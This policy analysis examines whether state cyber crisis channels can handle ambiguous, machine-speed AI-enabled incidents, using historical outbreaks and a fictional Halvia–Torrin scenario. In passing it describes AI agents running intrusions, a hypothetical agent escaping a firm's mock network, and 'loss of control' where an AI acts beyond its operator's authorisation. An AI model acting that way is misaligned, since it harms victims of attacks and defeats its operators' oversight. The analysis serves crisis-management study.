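# Whether existing cyber crisis channels can manage ambiguous, machine-speed AI-enabled incidents

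## The channels that exist and what they are asked to do

A crisis channel is any standing arrangement through which states can reach each other about a dangerous incident. Some are telephone lines between presidents. Others are little more than lists of names, email addresses and phone numbers for the officials in each country who deal with attacks on computer networks. Governments built the earliest channels to manage nuclear crises. Since about 2010 they have been extending the idea to cyber incidents, because they worry that one state will mistake an accident, a crime or espionage for the start of a war and respond accordingly.

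The model for these channels is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Kevin Chen, in a 2023 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, traces that line to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when officials had to wait while staff decoded and translated messages. Diplomats class hotlines as confidence-building measures. In the cyber field, these are steps that states agree on to avoid misreading one another's conduct (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, counts six multilateral bodies that have adopted them, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in 2012 to the West African bloc ECOWAS in 2024. She also found that states could write the measures more easily than they could carry them out. Negotiators looked for wording that everybody could accept and left the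 practical details for later.

### Five kinds of channel

A hotline is a reserved line between leaders, ministries or militaries, on which one official speaks or writes and another answers. The United States and China set up a presidential line in 1998, after the Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1995–96, and President Clinton used it that year to ask President Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. In 2008 they added a telephone link between their defence ministries. Callers must give 48 hours' notice to use this link, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a 2026 proposal by Karson and Koh from the research group IAPS. Chinese officials have more than once left American calls unanswered in a crisis.

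Risk reduction centres work a level below the leaders. They are permanent offices, staffed around the clock, that pass formal messages between governments. The standard example is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow linked in 1987. The State Department runs the American centre, with a serving senior officer as deputy director, and the Ministry of Defence runs the Russian one. The staff refer each question to whoever in their government can answer it and do not settle anything themselves.

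Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) are groups of technicians who handle intrusions and outbreaks for a country, a company or a university. They talk to each other constantly, even when there is no crisis. Their global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), has 874 member teams in 118 countries, its delegate told a UN meeting in July 2026. The delegate added that the teams coordinate in real time, often through informal channels (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, unofficial machine transcript).

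In June 2013 the United States and Russia adapted all three of these arrangements to cyber incidents. The terms are in the White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

- The two national CERTs would exchange technical information, on a continuing basis, about malware and other malicious traffic that appeared to come from each other's territory.
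- The risk reduction centres would carry formal inquiries about cyber incidents of national concern, using their existing round-the-clock staff.
- A secure voice line would connect the US Cybersecurity Coordinator, a White House official, with the Deputy Secretary of the Russian Security Council. Engineers would build it into the hotline system that the leaders already had.

In their joint statement (Obama administration, 2013), the two presidents reserved the voice line for potentially dangerous situations and assigned the centres urgent messages that might prevent misperception. They graded the links by seriousness, so that technicians would handle routine traffic, duty officers would handle awkward questions, and senior officials would talk only if the situation looked dangerous.

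A notification pledge is a promise, usually political rather than legally binding, to tell another state about certain incidents. The message has to go through one of the other channels, and that channel's staff answer it. The 2013 package comes close to containing such a pledge. The White House put the link between the risk reduction centres under the title of exchanging notifications, but its fact sheet describes inquiries that either government may make and lists no incident that a government must volunteer. Karson and Koh proposed a voluntary notification arrangement for AI incidents some months before the United States and China agreed an AI incident channel in September 2026.

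The remaining kind, the contact directory, is the simplest. Each state names the officials other states should contact about a cyber incident, and a secretariat keeps the list. Several regional bodies run directories, and the UN has run a global one since 2024.

### The UN points-of-contact directory

A UN expert group first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in 2013, and another proposed a directory of them in 2015. States agreed to create it in 2022 in the Open-Ended Working Group, a negotiating forum. The UN secretariat invited nominations on 8 January 2024 and opened the directory on 9 May with 92 states. *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), an event notice from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, put the figure at more than 120 of the 193 UN members that October. States can name both diplomats and technicians, as Botswana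 has.

The directory's permitted uses are narrower than its reach. In an early 2023 paper circulated to members by the OEWG (2023), the working group's chair proposed that the directory should be practical, politically neutral and respectful of sovereignty. Participation is voluntary. Some delegations suggested additions, such as a platform for sharing information in real time or a procedure for resolving disputes, but others raised concerns. Some states also objected to anyone using the directory to pass political judgement on another state's conduct. Dominioni's account suggests that practical proposals succeeded mainly when their sponsors tied them to the directory itself. Exercises and tests won little support as separate measures but passed once delegations presented them as ways to maintain the directory.

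After reviewing how secretariats maintain contact directories, UNIDIR (2023) advised regular requests for updates, because officials change jobs and their numbers change too. A few secretariats were already running "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a trial message. For the UN's version, the Office for Disarmament Affairs emails every listed contact and asks for confirmation of receipt within 24 hours. It sent the first ping in June 2024. *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (Digital Watch, 2024) had given 10 June as the planned date. In March 2025, the Office ran a first simulation exercise with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union.

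A ping shows that an address works and that somebody reads it within a day, but not whether that person can find anything out or whether a foreign government in trouble would think to write to them. Argentina's delegate made a similar point at the UN in July 2026, saying that connectivity tests alone will not make the directory succeed because states must also become confident enough to use it when needed.

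By then the directory had passed to the Global Mechanism, the working group's permanent successor. UNODA, the disarmament office, records that the General Assembly endorsed the Mechanism through resolution 80/16. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, it meets in plenary every year, has two thematic groups and faces a review conference every five years. Its first substantive plenary took place on 20–24 July 2026, and the thematic groups are scheduled to meet in December. Under the working group's final report, the Mechanism took over the directory along with a mandate for regular pings and simulations. It also inherited unfinished work on a template that contacts could use when writing to each other. States asked the secretariat for one in 2024, and the disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025, but states have yet to agree on a standard version.

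At the July plenary, almost every delegation that discussed the directory praised it, but a fair number also asked others not to rely on it too heavily. Tonga, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, noted that some states were still completing their nominations and asked that requests be proportionate to what small administrations can handle. The European Union described the directory as a help to states that lack other means of contact, not a replacement for existing ones. According to the United Nations transcript of the next morning's meeting, Australia's delegate warned against creating unreasonable expectations of a response. NAIIS, a Russian information security association, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that the Russian delegation wanted more, pressing both for improvements to the directory and for legally binding agreements.

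The EU's description probably fits best. Rivals that already have a hotline do not need a UN directory to reach each other. The directory helps most when an attack runs through servers in a third country that the victim rarely deals with, and the victim needs to find out quickly whom to ask there.

### What a channel has to do

A message about an incident is useful only if it reaches the other side, identifies its sender, describes the incident, says something about responsibility, is believed, and leads to action. A failure at one step usually makes the later steps pointless. Existing channels handle the early steps well and the later ones progressively worse.

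Most of the effort has gone into establishing contact. A risk reduction centre with staff on duty all night does this well, but a directory entry depends on the person listed, who in small states has other work. Vanuatu's delegate listed the UN directory, a separate 24-hour network under the UN cybercrime convention, links between CERTs and several regional arrangements, and said that the same few officials often operate all of them. Vanuatu complained that more channels do not increase confidence if nobody is certain what happens when one is used.

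Identifying the sender is easy on a closed line, because only one office can be at the other end. In a directory, each state vouches for its contacts by nominating them, so the guarantee is reliable only if the entries are up to date. CERT staff rely largely on personal acquaintance, and answer because they know who is asking.

States need a common vocabulary to describe an incident, but they have declined to write one. Several delegations to the working group proposed a shared glossary of technical terms. Others opposed it as slow and unlikely to succeed, and the reports instead encouraged states to share their national definitions. Without a common glossary or template, two contacts could reach each other and still disagree over what "severe" means. Karson and Koh think the gap is wider where AI is involved. They argue that the United States and China have no shared definitions or procedures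 for AI incidents, and that the people on existing hotlines lack the expertise to judge whether a technical report is alarming.

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is answerable for it. The designers of these channels have mostly tried to keep it out of them. The UN directory excludes it through its principle of political neutrality, and Karson and Koh would also limit their proposed channel to factual, technical information. They have a decent reason, since contacts will stop exchanging anything if every exchange risks turning into an accusation. But the government receiving the message mostly wants to know who did it. Of the channels described here, the 2013 link between the risk reduction centres comes closest to addressing that, since it at least lets one government formally put the question to another.

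It is harder to ensure that a message is believed, and no equipment can do that. Delegates in July relied instead on relationships formed before a crisis. Tonga gave the example of a 2025 attack on its health system, when existing ties with partners brought rapid help and eventually a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. This is a good example of how the system should work among friendly states, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government would accept an assurance (a statement that an act was not the sender's, was not intended or will stop) from a state it already suspects.

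Finally, someone has to act, which may mean blocking an address, shutting down a server, recalling an operation or holding off on retaliation. The people with the technical skill seldom have the authority. An engineer in a CERT can read the logs but cannot commit the government, while a deputy secretary of a security council is in roughly the opposite position. The 2013 package gave Washington and Moscow one line for technical staff and another for senior officials, and left each government to coordinate the two groups on its own side.

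### The incident these channels were not built for

One assumption behind these channels is that the operator behind an incident is a state, or at least somebody a state can identify and instruct. For example, under the 2013 arrangements, technicians were to sort malicious traffic by the territory it seemed to come from, and the centres were to direct inquiries to the other side's "competent authorities", which presumes that some authority there knows what happened or can find out.

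The other assumption is that people will make the decisions, at human speed. A caller on the US–China defence link gives two days' notice. A contact in the UN directory has a day to answer a routine test ping, though a worried contact may well reply in minutes. Even then, somebody has to read the message, ring a colleague, ask a superior and write back. Software can act at machine speed, in seconds or minutes, too fast for a person to approve each step.

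An AI agent strains both assumptions. The term means an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or logging in to other systems. Its operator may have told it to do one thing and not know that it is doing another. An ambiguous AI-enabled incident, in the sense that matters here, has three properties:

1. When the harm begins, no government can say with confidence who is behind it.
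2. The effects spread within minutes.
3. Possibly no human being ordered it.

The word "possibly" in that last line means that an attack a general ordered still qualifies if the victim cannot rule out a runaway agent. This is because the victim has to decide under the same uncertainty either way, and the general can exploit that uncertainty by blaming a machine.

None of the three properties is entirely new. Pleil describes how hard it already is to establish who is behind an attack when states hire proxies, attackers disguise their work as someone else's, or self-spreading malware goes far beyond its target. She also notes that no operation disguised as someone else's has yet escalated into conflict. Having all three properties at once is less familiar, and a channel that would cope with each alone can still fail when they are combined.

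Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Their proposed channel would cover malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, which is an AI system acting outside what its operator authorised in a way the operator did not foresee or cannot promptly stop. Hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state would go elsewhere. This division is sensible on paper but hard to apply in the first half hour of an ambiguous incident, when nobody knows whether it is a hostile act by a state. The proposed channel would be the most useful one for finding out, but whether to use it depends on the answer.

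In this invented case, Halvia and Torrin are rival states with poor relations. They have a defence telephone link, and both have contacts in the UN directory. At 02:10 on a Sunday, while Halvia's navy is on exercise, malicious software starts locking the scheduling systems at Halvia's largest port. By 02:22 it has reached three more ports and a regional electricity company, getting in a different way each time. Halvia's CERT traces the commands to rented servers in Torrin and finds code resembling a tool that Halvia has previously attributed to Torrin's military intelligence.

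Torrin's military may have ordered the attack. A third party may have rented the servers and copied the code. A private security firm in Torrin may also have been testing an AI agent on a mock network when the agent got out, in which case Torrin's government has not heard about it yet. At 02:30 Halvia's duty officer starts looking for someone in Torrin to call. Halvia's cabinet meets at 03:00 to decide whether to cut its network links with Torrin and knock out the servers with its own cyber operation.

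## How fast global outbreaks spread and who contained them, from Slammer to NotPetya

Real software has spread faster than the fictional outbreak in Halvia's ports. Four outbreaks between 2003 and 2017 are documented well enough to show how quickly they spread, what they damaged and who stopped them. None involved an AI system, but they are the best available evidence of what a crisis channel has to handle when harm spreads by itself, and of whether governments tried to use one.

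### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already issued a fix, and began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its spread using traffic logs from monitored networks. The paper reports that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and counts about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour. The same team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimates that the number of infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds.

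If an outbreak starts with one infected machine and the number doubles every 8.5 seconds, 2^(*t*/8.5) machines are infected after *t* seconds. That is 1,024 machines after ten doublings and 65,536 after sixteen. If growth never slows, the outbreak reaches 75,000 machines in about 140 seconds, after slightly more than sixteen doublings.

The doubling time follows from how the worm spread. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses, at an average of about 4,000 a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, roughly one attempt in 57,000 succeeded, so an infected machine found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because each victim immediately started searching too, infections would double about every ten seconds. The measured doubling time is a little shorter, as expected if more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable, and Moore and colleagues treat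 their count as a minimum.

The worm took ten minutes rather than 140 seconds partly because more and more of its attempts landed on machines it had already infected. But this effect was small, since on the standard growth curve for a limited population it would have increased the time needed to infect 90 percent of the machines to only about 165 seconds.

Slammer's speed depended mainly on bandwidth. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, and its population took 37 minutes to double. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so each copy transmitted as fast as its internet line allowed. Copies on the same network soon competed for the same line, so each new copy added fewer infection attempts. After about three minutes the worldwide total levelled off at just over 55 million attempts a second. At that rate, random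 attempts need about three more minutes to hit 90 percent of all addresses, for a total of about six. Some networks also collapsed under the load, which slowed the worm further.

According to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, growth followed the textbook curve only for about the first 40 seconds, which does not fit this account. A worm starting from one machine would infect only about 26 in that time, far too few to congest anything. Presumably the worm started on many machines, or the 40 seconds count from when the monitors first detected it. Errors in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored addresses, so nobody has an accurate count for the first minutes. The 140 seconds is an estimate of how fast such a worm could spread, not a reconstruction of what happened that morning.

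Slammer did its damage through the traffic it generated, since it carried no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Within an hour, which was quick by the standards of the time, many network operators had set their routers to discard anything addressed to the port Slammer used, which little legitimate traffic needed. That cleared the congestion but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all of its victims. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to such worms by hand and that defences would have to be automatic.

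The Slammer paper describes operators acting site by site and mentions no contact between governments. A paper about network traffic might not mention such contact even if it happened, but governments also had very little to discuss. About 43 percent of the infected machines were in the United States, 12 percent in South Korea and 6 percent in China, and the worm had finished spreading before any ministry could have known about it.

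### Conficker, 2008–09

The Conficker worm spread slowly enough for people to organise against it. On 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to break into a monitoring network run by SRI International, a research institute. The number began to climb at six that evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning, doubling roughly every three hours. That was more than a thousand times slower than Slammer. These figures appear in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 participants. By late December SRI put the total at 1 to 1.5 million infected machines. Most later estimates of the peak exceed five million, and one reaches 15 million.

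Conficker spread widely but did little visible harm. It infected computers at the British defence ministry and in the French and German armed forces. It enrolled the machines it infected in a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers that one operator can command, which lay idle at first. In April 2009 its operator used part of the botnet to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, and apparently never used the botnet again. The first version avoided computers with Ukrainian keyboards, so some researchers suspected an author in that region. Others suspected a state, though there was little public evidence for this. Security staff spent months dealing with the botnet without knowing who controlled it or why. Halvia's cabinet faces similar uncertainty at 03:00, but with much less time.

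Every day, each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them all for new instructions. The attacker only had to register one of those addresses to control the machines. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the lists in advance and register the addresses first. They pointed the addresses at sinkholes, servers that receive the traffic meant for the attacker and record which machines sent it.

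Registering 250 addresses a day required cooperation. Shadowserver, a non-profit security foundation, set up an email list on 28 January 2009, and the main participants met at a conference in Atlanta the following week. They included Microsoft, ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system) and the companies that run address endings such as .com and .info. ICANN waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do before. The group announced itself on 12 February as the Conficker Working Group. It had no official sponsor, and many members worked on it at night and on weekends.

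The worm's author was watching the defenders, and a new version appeared later that month with code to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. The addresses used more than 100 national endings, such as .de and .br, and each infected machine would try 500 of the 50,000. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of over 100 countries to block them. ICANN had never run an emergency across all the national registries, and its staff used whatever contacts they had. Some registries wanted court orders before they would act. One accused ICANN of threatening it, which The Rendon Group attributes to a misunderstanding. Most cooperated, and nothing happened on 1 April.

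The defence was fragile, however. An infected machine running an early version tried every address on its list, so the group had to register them all. Members missed two in March, and close to a million machines moved to the new version. A missed address mattered less for those machines, because only about one in a hundred would try it on any given day. They could also pass updates directly to one another, which registering addresses could not prevent. ICANN (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

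The group came closest to diplomacy with a rival state when it needed help from China's national registry, which has strong ties to the government. Members expected difficulty and prepared the request carefully. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked all the affected addresses, including some that already had owners. However, they kept their own sinkhole data, and attempts to exchange data between China and the United States caused friction in the group. A private committee had thus obtained technical help from Beijing by making a specific request that accused nobody. The Rendon Group records no use of a government hotline. One member described Washington's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although others had personal contacts in the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Members said they mostly gave the government information and seldom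 received any back.

Cleaning the infected machines went badly, and some members of the working group called it an outright failure. At least five million computers still carried the worm when The Rendon Group finished its interviews. The working group had stopped the author from sending commands to the worm, but nobody had identified the author.

### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. The first signs appeared at about 9 a.m. British time on Friday 12 May 2017. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, soon estimated that WannaCry had hit about 190,000 computers in more than 150 countries, and listed health, energy, transport, finance and telecoms operators among the victims (ENISA,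 *WannaCry Ransomware*, 2017).

The most detailed record of WannaCry's damage comes from England's health service. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack affected at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. It locked 34 of the trusts out of their devices. The other 46 kept access but were still disrupted, some because they had shut down email and other systems when central advice didn't come in time. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

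NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and took over coordination at 6:45 pm, almost ten hours after the outbreak began. The Department of Health had a plan for cyber attacks but had never tested it locally. Even within one country's health system, staff did not know who was in charge, so they reported the attack to different bodies, including the police. Trusts that had turned off their email could not receive advice that way, and people used telephones and WhatsApp instead.

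Marcus Hutchins, a researcher in England who writes as MalwareTech, was on a week's holiday when he stopped WannaCry. He came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm and found reports of NHS systems failing across the country. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he describes getting a copy of the program from a fellow researcher and noticing that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infections, as he had done with thousands of others in his work on botnets. Silicon UK puts the registration at around 4:30 pm.

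Hutchins did not know at first that registering the address had stopped WannaCry from encrypting newly infected machines. The ransomware tried the address every time it started and encrypted the machine only if nothing answered. Just before half past six, an employee who had read the code wrongly told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Another researcher had already posted the correct reading online, and Hutchins confirmed it by blocking the address on a test machine and watching the ransomware run. He thinks the check was probably a clumsy way for the program to detect that an analyst was examining it. For roughly two hours he could not have told any government that the outbreak was contained, and for part of that time he feared he had made it worse.

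His fix did nothing for machines that the worm had already encrypted, and a new version could use a different address or none. A version with a different address appeared within three days, and a private firm registered that address too (Check Point Research, *WannaCry*, 2017). The worm kept spreading harmlessly. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins says that it still circulates and that it reached somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers in all.

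Government agencies did help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made sure that nobody mistook his sinkholes for the criminals' own servers. Both receive connections from thousands of infected machines, so a foreign government that saw only the traffic might have confused them. The FBI and Shadowserver spread the warning to victims outside Britain. The EU's members exchanged information through their network of national response teams, the first time they had used it for a real incident. In a note to ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Cybersecurity* (2017), the European Commission nevertheless credited an individual researcher with limiting the damage.

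### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, and mostly in Europe. ENISA's *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017) cites Microsoft's evidence that some infections began with the legitimate update process for M.E.Doc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use. In those cases the victims' own software fetched the malicious code, so the attackers did not need to search the internet at random for targets. Inside an organisation, NotPetya moved between machines using stolen passwords and the tool that WannaCry had used. ISSP, a Ukrainian security firm, watched it bring down a large bank's network in 45 seconds.

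NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. The shipping company Maersk lost between $250 million and $300 million.

NotPetya had no web address that a researcher could register to halt it everywhere. Organisations contained it one at a time by disconnecting their networks, and then rebuilt. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but no backups of the machines that hold the directory of users and permissions, and it could not restart the rest without them. Its staff found one intact copy of the directory in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The company's chairman said staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

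The EU's response teams used their network again, chaired by Estonia's team. ENISA called the exchange secure and prompt and thought it had improved national responses. This is the agency's own assessment, published while the response was under way, and it gives no times or examples. It is still modest evidence in favour of technical channels among states that trust one another. There is no public record of Kyiv or any Western capital using a hotline to Moscow to slow the outbreak.

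### What governments could have added

People with technical access contained these outbreaks, and most of them worked for companies, universities or themselves. Governments were more vocal afterwards, when they assigned blame. The United States accused North Korea over WannaCry in December 2017, and Western governments accused Russia over NotPetya in February 2018, long after anyone could limit the damage. Governments may have called each other privately while the outbreaks were spreading, but nothing in these accounts suggests that such calls changed the outcome.

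A call from the government responsible might have helped contain WannaCry, though. The host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, who believes North Korea was behind the attack, suspects, partly because the program's makers had no way to tell which victims had paid, that it escaped before they had finished it. If that is right, somebody in Pyongyang could have ended the outbreak that morning by telling any foreign contact which web address to register. The quickest way to stop a runaway program may be for its owner to explain how it works, but a government has a strong reason not to, because it would be admitting responsibility.

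The record of private containment is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the same methods would work against AI-enabled incidents. MalwareTech argues that "machine speed" is decades old and does not depend on AI. Ordinary code runs far faster than a language model, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. He is right about speed, but Slammer's filters and WannaCry's registered address worked because every copy of each worm behaved the same way, so one fix worked against all of them. Conficker's author changed the code over weeks in response to the defenders, and that alone nearly defeated a group of several hundred people. An AI agent that picks a new way into each network, as the one in Halvia's ports may be doing, would be slower than Slammer but probably much harder to stop with one filter.

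### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

A faulty software update, rather than an attack, caused the widest disruption of this kind. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent the update to customers of its protective software, which runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines, more than a hundred times the number Slammer infected. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed treatment and broadcasters went off air. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

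In the first hours, an outsider could easily have mistaken the CrowdStrike outage for sabotage. NotPetya had also arrived as an update from a trusted supplier, and a malicious update and a faulty one look much the same to a victim. Australia's national cyber security coordinator posted during the Australian afternoon that she had no information to suggest a cyber security incident, but she did not rule one out. At about 09:45 UTC, some five and a half hours after the update went out, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, clearly denied that it was an attack.

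Even that was fast, and conditions were favourable. CrowdStrike could see from its own release records exactly what it had changed, and its engineers had already withdrawn the file. Kurtz was also admitting an expensive mistake, which made him easier to believe than an official with something to hide. No government knew enough to make that statement before the company did.

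## The time a call takes against the time available

CrowdStrike took five and a half hours to say clearly that there had been no attack, even though it was only explaining its own mistake. A government asking a rival about an incident needs more steps. The question has to go up one hierarchy, across a language barrier and down another hierarchy to somebody who can look at a server, and then the answer has to come back.

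### A budget for one call

Nine steps separate the first damage from the first useful reply. The victim's technicians have to detect the attack and recognise that it is serious. Someone has to brief a decision-maker, who has to approve the call, and staff have to connect and translate it. In the other country, the person who answers has to reach technical staff, who have to investigate before their government can approve and send a reply.

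Detection times vary widely. A port shutdown is obvious at once, but a quiet intruder can stay for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery for the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage cases. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit, has published timings for an attack run mostly by AI agents, in which intruders got into its ticketing system on 21 September 2026. DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain the damage, according to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*. A professional team would probably have been quicker, because the volunteers had to gather in person. But England's health service, which had professionals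 on duty during WannaCry, took about seven hours from the first signs to declare a major incident.

Governments don't publish how long it takes to brief a minister at night or to get permission to call a rival government, so those times can only be estimated.

Karson and Koh state that the US–China Defence Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, but that applies only to ordinary calls. Under an annex that the two countries agreed in September 2015, either side may request a call in a crisis with no advance notice. The arrangement is voluntary, and its full terms are in the US Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). The request must be in writing and name both officials. The other side then has 24 hours to accept or refuse in writing, and the two should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal. Neither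 period is shorter in a crisis, though either side may offer a substitute if the official requested is unavailable.

Calls through other offices have taken about as long. China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the American ambassador after military aircraft collided in 2001. Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes both cases.

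A better hotline does not speed up the investigation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the AI model Claude, spent ten days mapping an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group and calls GTG-1002. The attackers had used Claude, so Anthropic had many of the records on its own systems. A government that has to ask a hosting company about a rented server on a Sunday night starts with much less information.

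The table compares these durations with estimated times for a fast case, in which Halvia calls Torrin and everything goes well.

| Step | Fast case | Time in Halvia | Documented durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 minutes | 02:20 | 19 minutes at DIVD (Columbus); median of 14 days in 2025 (Kutscher) |
| Recognise as serious | 10 minutes | 02:30 | About 7 hours in England's health service, 2017 |
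| Brief a decision-maker | 15 minutes | 02:45 | None |
| Approve the call | 15 minutes | 03:00 | None |
| Connect | 10 minutes | 03:10 | Up to 24 hours for a written answer to the request (Department of Defense); 12 hours in 2001 (Freeman and McFarland) |
| Translate and explain | 15 minutes | 03:25 | None |
| Reach technical staff | 30 minutes | 03:55 | 24 hours allowed for a UN directory test |
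| Investigate | 60 minutes | 04:55 | 10 days for GTG-1002 (Anthropic) |
| Approve and send a reply | 20 minutes | 05:15 | "Days if not longer" for China in a crisis (Freeman and McFarland) |

Halvia's cabinet meets at 03:00. Halvia gets its question through at 03:25 and receives an answer at 05:15, about three hours after the first machine locked. The answer helps only if the ministers are willing to wait more than two hours without acting while a fourth or fifth port goes down.

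Some of the steps can overlap. Halvia's emergency response team could call Torrin's at 02:30 without asking a minister, and if the Torrin engineer found the right server within an hour, Halvia would have some information by about 03:40. The engineer could describe the server but not speak for his government. Text messages would also save time. Freeman and McFarland cite the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion that a text line could let a junior official confirm receipt without formally replying. Halvia would then at least know that someone in Torrin had seen its message.

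### How fast intruders move

Since 2018 the security industry has measured intruders' speed by breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine it compromises to another on the same network. The average was 1 hour 58 minutes in the 2018 report from CrowdStrike, which introduced the measure, and 48 minutes in 2024. In 2025 the average for criminal groups was 29 minutes. The fastest breakout that year took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes of the break-in, according to CrowdStrike (2026).

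AI explains less of this speed than the headlines suggest. CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second case to AI, according to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026), and the average covers only those criminal intrusions in which the company saw the intruder move. George Kurtz, its chief executive, has since described the 27-second case as human speed with better tools. Mandiant found that criminals who broke in typically took more than eight hours to hand their access to a second group in 2022 but 22 seconds in 2025, because they now install the second group's software during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches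 became the direct result of AI.

In the evidence from 2026, agents did more of the work. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics within 29 seconds of running into security controls. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. Amazon's head of security described an agent that carried out a complete attack on one of the company's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, without any syntax errors.

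In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks' response team, Unit 42, reported in February 2026, attackers needed 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, four times faster than a year earlier. In September the same team described a breach of a company network in which AI agents helped an attacker finish weeks of work in just under ten hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). David Kennedy, a consultant, said on television that agents had robbed and encrypted one of his customers in 14 minutes, and that the customer noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, nobody has independently verified this.

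Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell protection against fast attackers and naturally publicise the fastest cases. A decoy system is also built to be broken into. A fair summary would be that an agent can get through a weakly defended network in well under an hour, but well-planned intrusions still take most of a day.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has less commercial interest in the results than AI companies do, measures how long a task would take a human expert and then checks whether a model can finish it unaided. This measures how much an agent can do alone, not how quickly it works. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the length of cyber task that leading models complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling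 time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

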